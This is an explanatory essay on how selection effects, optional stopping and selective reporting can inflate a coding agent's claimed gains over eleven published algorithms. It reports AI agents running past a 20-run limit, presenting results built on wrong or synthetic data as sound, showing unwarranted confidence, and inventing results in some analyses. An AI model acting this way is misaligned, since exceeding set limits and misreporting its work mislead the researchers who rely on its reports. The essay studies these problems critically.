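# Can an AI agent's report that it improved every baseline be trusted? Winner's curse and selective reporting in claimed algorithmic gains

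## What the agent reported, and the terms needed to judge it

A coding agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues with little human direction. Researchers use such agents to improve existing algorithms. Someone supplies a published method and a way to score it, and the agent repeatedly edits the code and measures the score until it improves. Automated searches of this kind are older than language models, and computer scientists have learned that the score can improve when the method has not. The measurement may have been lucky, the older method may have had poor settings, the new code may contain a bug, or the failed attempts may have gone unreported. These searches also find real improvements, some very large. A reader who sees only the final claim often cannot tell which of these has happened.

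In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (April 2026), Suwannik used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to improve eleven published algorithms, each from a different area of computing, including image segmentation, network security and bioinformatics. Claude Code reported that it had beaten the published result in all eleven, each within one working day.

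### How the study worked

Suwannik searched for suitable papers with ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes a report with citations. A paper qualified if it had Python or C++ code on GitHub and public data, if the code could run on at least two datasets within 30 seconds, and if it had appeared after 2021 in a journal from the top two quartiles of its field. The time limit keeps twenty attempts practical, and Suwannik relaxed it for the machine-learning experiment because training takes longer. Suwannik found the combinatorial optimisation paper, the first of the eleven, through a seminar where students presented it rather than through Deep Research.

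These filters are sensible for a feasibility study, but they select the papers on which an agent is most likely to succeed. Eleven successes on small, fast, open implementations therefore don't show how well an agent would do on algorithm papers in general.

For the improvement stage, Suwannik put the paper's PDF in a folder, opened Claude Code there and gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt. Suwannik asked it to read the paper and choose one metric and one dataset with "clear potential for improvement". The agent then had to reproduce the paper's baseline, using the original code or data where available, write a more effective implementation, and refine it over at most 20 runs, stopping as soon as a result beat the paper's figure. Sessions started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Suwannik switched to Claude Opus 4.6 several times after reaching usage limits.

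The reported gains differ in kind. The agent's image segmentation method was more than 1000 times faster than the published one, and its combinatorial optimisation method was 193 times faster. In graph machine learning, the gain was 8% in accuracy. For four of the eleven papers, Suwannik's results table gives only the direction of the change, not its size: lower sparsity, higher F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), reduced error and reduced runtime.

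"Eleven out of eleven" counts experiments, each of which could include many attempts. An experiment is all the work on one paper, and it could contain up to 20 runs, where a run is one version of the code, executed and scored. In the graph machine learning experiment, the agent had not beaten the baseline after 20 runs. Although it had titled its twentieth plan as a final approach, it continued past the limit to run 38. If the other ten experiments stayed within 20 runs, the total is between 48 (ten successes on the first try, plus the 38) and 238. An experiment counts as a failure only if every run in it fails, so a perfect record is much easier to achieve than it would be with one run per experiment.

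### The log and the published paper

Suwannik required the agent to keep a log. For every run, it had to save three numbered files: the script, the results, and a plan. The plan had to state the hypothesis, the changes since the last run, how the results compared with earlier runs and the baseline, and the next step. The agent also had to keep a summary file of the main findings and its exchanges with the human researcher. An outsider with all these files could count the failed runs and see which comparisons the agent made.

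The paper reports little of it. The results table has no run counts, and the text gives one only for graph machine learning, which had 38 runs. The paper doesn't link to the logs or the improved code. The early experiments probably also left less detailed logs, because Suwannik added the result and summary files to the prompt only after seeing how those experiments went.

Suwannik also does not say whether the agent tried and failed to improve any other target papers. There may have been none, but if there were nine, the full record would be eleven out of twenty rather than eleven out of eleven, and the published table could look exactly the same.

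Even a complete release would depend on how well the agent kept its log. The numbered files follow a prompt that Filip Stappers wrote when he gave Claude an open problem of Donald Knuth's. Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that Stappers told the agent to update its plan file after every run, without exception, and still had to remind it "again and again" to document its progress. Some earlier search results were lost when he restarted after errors. Knuth nevertheless proved the resulting construction correct. A patchy log doesn't count against a result that can be verified directly, but it matters much more when the evidence is a score.

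Missing logs are common in this field, more so than missing code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined the public record of 24 research systems, nearly all built on language models. They found released code for 83% of the systems, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For 67%, the developers disclosed how they had selected the results they reported, though this figure is less reliable because a second reader agreed with the coding of that item only 60% of the time. Run counts take very little space to report. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents working on Quran recitation data, gives them in a table with one line per session. In the first Claude Code session, the agent made 13 attempts, kept nine and discarded four.

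### What Suwannik did not check

Suwannik acknowledges the study's limits. Nobody audited the agent's code line by line or searched the literature for earlier reports of the same improvements. Suwannik accepted the results as the agent reported them, without running the code outside the agent's session, and calls them "preliminary and requiring replication". Each headline result concerns one metric on one dataset, which the agent itself chose in many experiments.

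Suwannik supervised the work and caught several errors. In some cases the agent had misidentified dataset files or used synthetic data, and it presented plausible results with no sign that they needed checking. In at least one experiment it was unclear which row of the original paper's table the agent should beat, and the mistake was discovered only later. Sometimes Suwannik judged a dataset too small to be reliable and told the agent to switch. Suwannik deserves credit for reporting these cases, but they are also a reason for caution about the other results, because reading the outputs revealed this many problems and nobody has yet read the code closely.

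The claim loses its caution when it is repeated. In the abstract, Claude Code "reported" that all eleven experiments yielded improvements. In the introduction, the pipeline "achieved" them. A blog post from the same month, *Using Codex CLI to Improve Published Algorithms* (2026), states that the tool "improved performance across all eleven computational domains tested". The post includes the warning about unaudited code but omits the rule that the agent stopped at its first success.

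### Terms

An invented example can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose an agent has to improve a program that separates spam from legitimate email.

The **baseline** is the existing method, or its published score. If a published filter sorts 80% of messages correctly, a new filter has to beat 80%. That figure can come from the paper or from running the old code, and the two may disagree. In Suwannik's pattern mining experiment, the code on GitHub found a different number of patterns from the number in the paper. Letting the agent read the paper before it reproduces anything is also risky. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code with and without the original PDF. Over all 221 tasks, the PDF raised accuracy slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5%. But on tasks that required diagnosing a failed execution, accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% with the PDF, because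 the agent tended to give the number printed in the paper. An agent's claim that it reproduced a baseline therefore needs to be checked against the actual output.

A **seed** is the number that starts a program's random choices. The same spam filter, trained twice with different seeds, may score 79% and then 82%. The **noise floor** is the amount by which a score moves between repeats of the same method, and a gain has to exceed it to count. Scores also vary between whole agent sessions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, three Claude Code sessions with identical settings ended with best scores of 0.0875, 0.0852 and 0.0621, on a scale where lower is better. The last is 29% below the first. Suwannik does not report repeating any experiment.

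If the agent writes twenty versions of the filter, scores each on the same 100 messages and keeps the best, those 100 messages are the **selection set**. A **held-out set** might be another 1,000 messages used only to measure the chosen filter. People use "held-out" loosely, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reserve it for tasks that nobody used to select changes, checkpoints or settings. Among 90 studies of systems described as improving themselves, they found that 90% reported some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development, but only 60% met the stricter standard. Suwannik's prompt did not ask for a held-out set.

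The **winner's curse** is the upward bias in the measured score of whatever was chosen because it scored best. Suppose that all twenty filters are exactly as good as the baseline and would sort 80% of all email correctly. On a sample of only 100 messages, chance moves each score up or down by about four percentage points. If chance affects each filter independently, the best of the twenty will score about 87% on average. The agent reports a gain of seven points, but the same filter scores about 80% on the 1,000 held-out messages. The **overstatement** is the difference between the reported gain and the gain on a fresh measurement not used for selection, here the whole seven points. Chance tends to affect twenty variants of one program in similar ways, which makes the effect smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measure the overstatement this way.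 They have language models rewrite their own instructions, use a selection set of as few as 16 items to decide which rewrite to keep, and then measure its gain on 600 held-out items.

Selection can inflate scores much less in real cases than in the invented one. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimate that selection inflated the top score, shared by two models, by 0.9 points, from 78.3% to 79.2%. That correction is small, but the typical new record on the same leaderboard in 2025 raised the top score by only 0.8 points.

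### Three questions in one claim

At the end of the paper, Suwannik writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to deciding what to improve and verifying that the improvement is "real, general, and novel". Novelty matters for credit and publication, but a speedup is just as useful to its users if someone else found it first. To decide whether to believe the report, readers need to know whether the improvement is real and general, and how large it is. Saying that an experiment "yielded an improvement" does not distinguish between these properties.

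*Is the gain real?* The new program has to do the same job as the old one, and do it better in a fair comparison. A spam filter that runs faster because it skips every message with an attachment has a bug, since it no longer does the same job. The agent's own assurance is weak evidence that a gain is real. In an account of scientific computing projects carried out with agents, OpenAI found that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The best checks in those projects relied on something outside the agent, such as exact agreement with known output, parity with an existing tool, or simulated data with known answers. Suwannik's study has some checks of this type. In the computational physics experiment, the outputs matched the original on all tested cases, but the agent also reported this result, and Suwannik labels it unverified.

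*Is it as large as stated?* A gain can be real but smaller than reported. If the agent's filter scores 87% on the selection set and 83% on held-out mail, it has improved on the baseline by three points and overstated the improvement by four. Checking the size of a gain requires a fresh measurement, and how much the result matters depends on the claim. Few users would care if careful timing showed that a claimed thousandfold speedup was really six-hundredfold, but an 8% gain in accuracy has less room for error.

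*Does the gain hold beyond the chosen metric and dataset?* A new filter tuned on one company's mail may do no better than the old one on another company's mail, even if the first result was measured carefully. Chen and colleagues call it a scope gap when researchers test on a narrower range of tasks than their claim covers, and they point out that this gap can exist even if every reported number is sound. Closing it requires tests on other datasets and with the other metrics in the original paper, because repeating the test on the original dataset can't show whether the gain holds elsewhere. Suwannik already gives a partial answer for some of the eleven papers, noting that in some experiments the agent's method did better on the selected metric but worse on another.

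## How picking the best of several noisy results overstates the gain

In the spam example, the agent's seven-point gain did not exist, although no single measurement was biased. The error came from choosing a filter by its score and then using the same score to measure its quality.

Suppose two programs are equally good, and each one's score is independently equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high unless both are too low, which happens one time in four. The higher score is therefore a point too high three times in four and a point too low one time in four, so on average it is half a point too high. With more programs, it is less likely that all the scores are too low, so the average error of the highest score grows.

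### The formula

Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose each candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus noise that averages zero, and that both true gains and noise follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains (roughly, how far a typical candidate lies from the average) and e the standard deviation of the noise. If the true gains and noise are independent, the measured gains have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²).

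The search keeps the highest of K measured gains. If the gains are draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest exceeds the candidates' average by σ · κ_K on average. The value of κ_K is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20.

Only part of this lead is real. Candidates with high scores tend to be both better than average and luckier than average, in proportion to the two variances. Let h² = s²/σ² be the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. If h² is 0.2, then on average a fifth of any candidate's measured lead is real. That holds for the winner too, because the search used nothing except the scores to choose it. The rest of the lead is the overstatement:

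overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

Hu and Tang derive the formula in this form. They note that the real part of the lead, h² · σ · κ_K, is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' superiority will appear in their offspring.

Suppose twenty versions of a program have true gains with a standard deviation of half a point, and each is measured with one point of noise. Then σ is √1.25, or 1.12, and h² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The top-scoring version scores about 2.1 points above the average of the twenty, of which 0.4 points are real and 1.7 are luck. The table below repeats the calculation with other values, still for twenty versions.

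| Noise (e) | Real spread (s) | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.87 | 0 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.18 | 3.34 | 0.84 |

The measured leads in the first two rows are almost the same, although in the second row all twenty programs are equally good. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the winning score alone, so someone has to measure the noise floor.

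With noise of 0.1 points, 96% of the winner's lead is real. The search also finds a better program, with a true score 0.92 points above average, compared with 0.42 when the noise is one point, because a noisy search often passes over the best candidate. Large real differences between candidates also help, as the last row shows. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found a similar pattern when they simulated experiments that compare several treatments. The winner's uncorrected score was the best estimate of its value when the treatments differed a lot, and corrections were more useful when the treatments were similar.

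The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. κ_K is 1.87 for 20 runs, 2.16 for 40 and 3.24 for 1,000. If the programs are all equally good, cutting the runs from 20 to 10 reduces the overstatement by less than a fifth, whereas halving the noise halves it. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), overestimates κ_K for small searches. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

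All of these leads are relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the baseline. If the agent's edits in the first row make the program one point worse on average, the winner will appear to beat the baseline by 1.1 points but actually be 0.6 points worse. This is realistic for language models, since Hu and Tang found that most rewrites after the first did harm.

The formula gives an average over many searches and assumes a normal distribution. If true gains include a rare breakthrough, the formula discounts that breakthrough too heavily. Noise of a few per cent in a program's running time cannot produce a thousandfold speedup, however many versions the agent tries. A few badly broken candidates can make the formula discount the gain too little, because they widen the spread of true gains and so raise h², even if the good candidates barely differ from each other. The formula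 also assumes that the agent scores all K candidates before keeping the best. Suwannik's agent had instructions to stop at its first success, which requires a different calculation.

### Errors that candidates share, and data used twice

A gain is the difference between two scores, and the baseline's score is noisy too. If the agent runs the old program once and it happens to score a point too low, all twenty candidates look a point better than they are. The reported gain in the first row of the table would then be 3.1 points, though the real gain would still be only 0.4. Comparing the candidates with each other can't reveal this error because it is the same for all of them. Scoring only the winner again doesn't remove it either, so someone has to measure the baseline again too.

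Hu and Tang add this shared error to the formula as a separate term, which averages zero on fresh data. It cancels out over many experiments, though not within any one of them, and it no longer cancels if people choose comparisons because the baseline looks weak. The error can also make the agent's measured gain too small, because a published baseline score that was itself the best of many attempts is probably too high.

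Variants of one program also tend to share some of their noise. Noise common to all the candidates doesn't help any of them win, so e should include only the noise that differs between candidates. In Hu and Tang's runs, this differing noise made up about half of the noise variance (44 to 60%). If half of the variance in the first row of the table is shared, the winner's measured lead falls from 2.1 points to 1.6 and the overstatement from 1.7 to 1.1. The real part of the lead rises slightly, from 0.4 to 0.5, because the search picks more accurately. The shared noise still adds an error of typically 0.7 points, up or down, to every candidate's measured gain.

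Reusing the selection set causes a more serious problem. The formula describes a single choice on data not used in earlier choices, but agents usually work in rounds. They edit the current best program, score the edits on the same data, and keep an edit if it scores higher. After the first round, some of the current best program's score comes from luck on those items, and that luck carries over into later rounds because the items stay the same.

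A small edit leaves most of the program's answers unchanged, so the edited program keeps the luck in the earlier score. That luck cancels out when the agent compares the two versions, but it remains in the total gain over the original baseline, and each new round can add more. A large edit loses the luck, and its score is compared with an inflated one. The agent may then reject a real improvement and keep a program that it chose partly by accident. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Lock-in tends to make later overstatements smaller than the formula predicts, while accumulated luck makes the total overstatement larger, so the formula no longer gives the size of the error, which has to be measured on a held-out set. The problem is worse if the agent reads its own mistakes on the selection set, because it can then write changes that fix only those items.

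Fresh data in every round would avoid these complications, but the search could still go wrong. Hu and Tang prove that if every possible edit is equally harmful, the program gets steadily worse even though each accepted edit appears to improve it. Suppose an agent tries twenty edits per round, each of which makes the program half a point worse, and each measurement has one point of independent noise. In nearly every round, at least one edit will look like an improvement. After ten rounds, the logged gains will total about 14 points, but the program will be five points worse than at the start.

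### From oil leases to effect sizes

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, introduced the term "winner's curse" in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). Their company had already experienced the problem. Capen later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that in the early 1960s the company won nearly everything it bid for at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. For a later sale, several departments lowered their estimates without knowing that the others were doing the same, and the bids ended up so low that the company bought nothing.

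The engineers' explanation resembles the two-program example. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. The effect grows with the number of competitors. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) quotes the engineers as saying that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill."

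Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the second, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, but the winner may still profit. A real but overstated gain in an algorithm search fits the second form.

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have long argued about how often auction winners actually suffer from the curse. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler also describes two conflicting studies of leases in the Gulf of Mexico. One found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease on 1,223 leases. The other assumed different interest rates and oil prices and found that the companies would have made a profit, although 12 of the 18 firms and consortiums it examined would have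 earned more by bidding less.

One reason for the uncertainty is that bidders can protect themselves. Capen's group advised the company to bid only about 30% of what it thought a lease was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. A bidder who makes the right deduction avoids the winner's curse. An agent that reports its best raw score makes no deduction, so its report includes the full overstatement.

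The winner's curse can occur without competitors, when one person estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) described this version, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave it its name. The later paper showed that people who take their estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed by the option they choose, even if every estimate is unbiased.

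Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment from choosing among three options when each estimate has one point of noise. It is 0.85 points if the options are equally good, and it shrinks as their true values move apart. A faulty simulation made the original figures for unequal options too small, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007. When the true values are one point apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 points, rather than the 0.22 first reported. At two points apart, it is 0.21 points, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

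Published research has a similar bias, because researchers often report an effect only if it is statistically significant, which usually means that the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 for a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, but it can be much larger for small, noisy studies. One study had reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Gelman and Carlin judged from what is known about election campaigns that the true difference was unlikely to exceed two points. If it was two, the study had a 6% chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate would on average be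 9.7 times the true size and would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

A threshold can therefore mislead even with only one candidate. Hu and Tang give an example that also applies to code. Suppose a change makes a program one point worse, the measurement has one point of noise, and the agent keeps the change only if it seems to help. The average error over all such trials is zero, but among the changes the agent keeps, the measured effect is on average 1.53 points too high. Trying only one version doesn't prevent this bias if failures go unreported. Gelman made the same point about randomised trials in *A chain as strong as its strongest link* (2023), writing that their estimates are unbiased, "but only if all results are reported".

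Gelman and Carlin also warn against using a study's own estimate of an effect to judge whether the study was big enough. In a small study, every significant estimate is large, so researchers who do this will conclude that their study was big enough. Gelman and Carlin recommend using an outside estimate instead. For an algorithm, this might be the gains that other methods have achieved on the same dataset. If those are typically about one point, an eight-point gain from a noisy test is worth measuring again before anyone builds on it.

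### Reported gains of 60% with no real effect

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe a form of the curse that is harder to remove. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers in which researchers fit a statistical model to past data, used it to choose better decisions, and reported how much those decisions would improve results. In all but two, the researchers estimated the improvement with a model instead of relying on observed outcomes. In 35, they used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

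Bastani and colleagues tested how misleading this can be by simulating the placement of refugees in American cities. Earlier studies had reported that data-driven matching could raise employment by 22 to 75%. The simulation had 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees. Each person's chance of finding work depended on personal characteristics and on the location, but no type of person did especially well in any particular place. With every location full, moving people around could change who found work but not the expected number who did, so the true gain from any matching was zero.

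Bastani and colleagues then trained a model on the past refugees, used it to assign 1,000 new ones, and had the same model predict the effect on employment. One of the earlier studies had used gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. With this method, the model predicted a gain of around 60%. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues caution against treating them as safer, because they did worse in other versions of the simulation.

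Bastani and colleagues say their simulation shows that this way of evaluating methods for matching refugees to cities would report a gain even if the methods didn't work. They say it cannot settle whether the published methods do work. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, the team behind one of the original studies produced new estimates of its gains that do not depend on a predictive model.

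The optimiser in this simulation and an agent that keeps the best of twenty programs both take the option with the highest estimated value, so both favour options whose estimates are too high. The optimiser has far more to choose from, since it picks one of 43 locations for each of 1,000 people.

The main difference is where the estimates come from. An agent can run and score every program, so each score is right on average, and a fresh test of the winner gives an unbiased measurement of its quality. In the refugee problem, nobody has seen how people would have fared in places where they were never sent, so the model has to predict it. Some of the model's errors are systematic, and a second model trained on new data tends to repeat them. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment whose benefit rises with the dose and then collapses just before the maximum. A straight line fits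 nearly all of the data well, but it predicts the most benefit at the maximum dose, where the prediction is close to the highest possible benefit and the real benefit is zero. More data would not help, because the best-fitting line would still predict the most benefit at the maximum dose.

Suwannik's agent ran and scored its programs, so the 60% figure can't be used to estimate the size of the errors in its reports. The comparison becomes relevant when an agent tests its programs on a substitute for the real task, such as a predictive model or synthetic data. Suwannik caught the agent using synthetic data in some of the experiments. Repeating a test on the substitute won't expose a program that does well only there.

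## Stopping at the first success and choosing what to measure

To save computation, Suwannik had told the agent to stop at its first success instead of completing all 20 runs. Statisticians call this optional stopping, which means ending a series of trials when the result looks good rather than at a point fixed beforehand.

### How often luck alone produces a win

Suppose nothing the agent writes is better than the published method. Each run still has some probability p of beating the published figure by luck. All 20 runs fail with probability (1 − p)^20, so the experiment ends in a false success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^20. The table gives this probability for four values of p, along with the chance that eleven such experiments all succeed. The last column shows how much a false success overstates the gain on average, in standard deviations of the noise.

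| Chance that one run wins by luck (p) | False success within 20 runs | Eleven false successes in eleven | Average overstatement of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.008 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.8 |

A perfect record is strong evidence that at least some of the gains are real if p is 0.05, but it is almost no evidence if p is 0.2, because luck alone would then usually produce it.

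The value of p depends on how noisy the score is and how large a margin counts as a win. Suwannik's prompt set no minimum margin, and the agent sometimes stopped at an improvement that Suwannik calls marginal. If a new program is only as good as the old one, and noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, half of its runs will score above the old program's true score. So p can approach one half, and the agent then needs only two runs on average to report a success. If the agent's edits make the program worse, p is lower. For a speedup of several hundredfold, p is practically zero, so the table matters for narrow gains on noisy scores and gives no reason to doubt the largest of the eleven gains.

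The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they all have the same p, and that luck did not affect the published figure. None of these assumptions is quite true. Versions of one program scored on the same data tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which lowers the chance of at least one win for a given average p.

The published figure is usually a noisy measurement too. If it came from a single run of an equally good program, the agent's 20 scores and the paper's score are 21 draws from the same distribution. The agent fails only if the paper's score is the highest, so the chance of a false success is 20/21, or 0.95, and the chance of beating all eleven baselines this way is 0.58. If the original researchers instead reported the best of 20 attempts of their own, the highest of the 40 scores is as likely to be theirs as the agent's. The chance of a false success then drops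 to one half, and the chance of eleven in eleven drops to 1 in 2,048. A perfect record is therefore much stronger evidence of real improvement when each published figure was also the best of many attempts.

In the graph machine learning experiment, the agent failed 20 times and continued until run 38, which gives a little evidence about p. If each run had an independent one-half chance of winning, 20 failures in a row would happen about once in a million experiments, so p must have been well below one half there. Ignoring the limit also made a lucky win more likely. With p at 0.05, the chance of a false success rises from 0.64 in 20 runs to 0.86 in 38.

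### Smaller false gains, and less evidence

Stopping early doesn't change the chance that at least one of the 20 runs beats the baseline, but it tends to reduce the reported gain. When p is one half, an agent that stops at its first win overstates the gain by 0.8 noise units on average, compared with 1.87 for an agent that completes all 20 runs and keeps the best.

This advantage almost disappears when lucky wins are rare. With p at 0.05, a run must be unusually lucky to win, so stopping at the first win overstates the gain by about 2.1 units. Completing all 20 runs and reporting the best one only if it beat the baseline would overstate the gain by about 2.2 units. A stricter margin therefore makes false wins less common but larger, as a significance threshold does in published research.

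Stopping early also keeps the agent from collecting useful evidence. Suppose the fourth run beats the baseline by half a point, and sixteen further runs with minor edits would have scattered evenly around the baseline. Anyone who saw all those scores would suspect that the fourth was lucky. Stopping early can also miss larger improvements, because an agent that stops at a small real gain doesn't look for a bigger one. Suwannik's results may therefore understate what the agent could have achieved on some of the papers.

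### Choosing the metric, the dataset and the paper

A paper that reports three metrics on four datasets gives twelve possible targets. Suwannik's agent had to beat only one of them, which it was supposed to choose before its first run.

If an agent tries several targets in turn and reports the one that works, the runs on all the targets count as chances for a false success. Three targets with 20 runs each give 60 chances, and if each run has a 0.05 probability of a false success, the probability of at least one is 0.95. Suwannik had a good reason to move the agent off datasets that were too small to be reliable, but each move also gave the agent another set of chances.

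Choosing only by reading the paper avoids this problem but can introduce another. A baseline can look easy to beat because the method is weak there or because it had an unlucky run. In the extreme case, a method's scores on six datasets differ only by luck, and the agent picks the dataset with the lowest score. A new program of the same quality will beat that score unless its own is the lowest of the seven, so p is 6/7, or 86%, on the first run. In practice, scores differ mainly because some datasets are harder than others, and an agent may correctly spot an inefficiency in the method. The bias is then much smaller, but it still favours the agent.

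Leaving out papers on which the agent failed has the same effect. With p at 0.05, eleven false successes in eleven papers would be very surprising, but someone who silently dropped every failure would collect eleven after about 17 papers on average. Nothing suggests that Suwannik did this, but readers can't rule it out without a count of attempted papers.

### How much the choice of data can change a result

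*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) uses a deliberately silly method to show how much the choice of datasets can affect a result. The archive is a public collection of datasets on which researchers compare ways of classifying time series. The method deletes the first quarter of every series and applies a standard distance measure to the rest. It beats the same measure applied to the whole series on all twenty datasets chosen for display, but it is no improvement on the full archive. The method uses no random numbers, so anyone who repeated the test on those twenty datasets would get the same twenty wins.

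In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 public datasets, then counted how many methods someone could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten could make the top three. With three datasets, seven could come first and twelve could make the top three.

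One of these methods, a neural network called Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet it came out best on sets of up to five datasets chosen to favour it. Roque and colleagues found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of misidentifying the best method by about 40%. They showed that a researcher could select datasets this way, but didn't investigate how often researchers do. Still, each of Suwannik's headline results rests on a single dataset, which leaves more room for a favourable choice than in any of these cases.

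Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, worked through the whole process with a failed idea of their own. They had tried to improve a standard method for predicting disease from gene activity by adding information about which genes work together, but this did not reduce the error rate in general. They then searched for a favourable result, as an ambitious researcher might. For each of four datasets, they chose the best of 12 ways to preselect genes, then the best of 11 variants of the method. Finally, they tested each winning combination on the three datasets not used to choose it.

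| Dataset | Samples | Error of the combination chosen on this dataset | Errors of the combinations chosen on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 22 | 12.9% | 18.0 to 27.4% |
| Leukaemia | 72 | 2.5% | 2.9 to 7.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 102 | 7.8% | 11.5 to 15.2% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 34.2% | 34.5 to 38.4% |

On every dataset, the combination chosen using that dataset had a lower measured error rate than the combinations chosen using the others. Part of the difference may be real, since a variant can suit one dataset better than another, but a user would be wrong to expect the lower error rate on new data. The gaps were widest on the smallest dataset, where error rates are noisiest. The comparison with other methods was also most favorable on that dataset, where the chosen variant beat all five, one of them by 27 percentage points. On the breast cancer data,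 it did slightly worse than one of the same five.

Jelizarow and colleagues note that human researchers try variants over several months and forget some of them, which makes it hard to correct for the search afterwards. An agent tries its variants in a day and can save every one, so the correction should be easier if the log is complete.

In *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022) used an automated search to imitate a researcher looking for a good demonstration. They tested Rock, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups. Rock had looked promising when it was introduced but did not generally beat its competitors in later studies. On one test problem, Two Moons, the points form two interlocking crescents. The researchers searched 100 combinations of the number of points and the amount of random scatter for Rock's largest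 lead over the best of four competitors. They found a combination on which Rock scored 0.79 and led by 0.36, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and 0 is no better than chance.

Luck explains little of that lead, since each combination's score was an average over ten randomly generated versions of the data. Rock did better under those conditions when all the algorithms used their ordinary settings, but a competitor called DBSCAN overtook it when the data had less scatter. Even on the winning combination, the lead depended on DBSCAN's settings. DBSCAN scored almost zero at first but 0.83 after Ullmann and colleagues tuned it, while Rock scored 0.79 after the same tuning effort.

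They also tested a version of Two Moons using data generated with 100 different seeds. DBSCAN was clearly better on average, but Rock did just as well on a few of the seeds. A researcher who used only one seed could pick one of those by accident and not know it.

The size of the loss on new data varies by field. In *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, a study of methods for grouping bacteria, the score of the selected clustering was on average about 20 to 30% lower on validation data. The drop was largest with 100 samples and smallest with 4,000.

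### What happened when thousands of AI analysts had the same data

The clustering and bioinformatics studies imitate what people might do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested language models directly. They gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. The agents made all other decisions, including which data to exclude and which statistical model to fit, and each had to say whether the data supported the hypothesis.

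Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses across three tasks, using two Claude models and two Qwen models. One task was to determine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already studied this question, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Another task used a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the last used American survey data on television news and political opinions. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity, which left 3,303.

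Even the analyses that passed gave widely different results. On the television question, some showed a positive effect and others a negative one. The differences came from ordinary decisions, such as how many other variables to adjust for and whether to pool survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents five versions of the instructions, which they call personas. One was neutral, one was sceptical and described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The other two told the agent to search through many analyses for the strongest support, and the more extreme of these also told it to succeed by any means and keep the instruction out of its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming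 trial. Under the same persona, the four models often differed substantially on the football and programming tasks but differed little on the television one.

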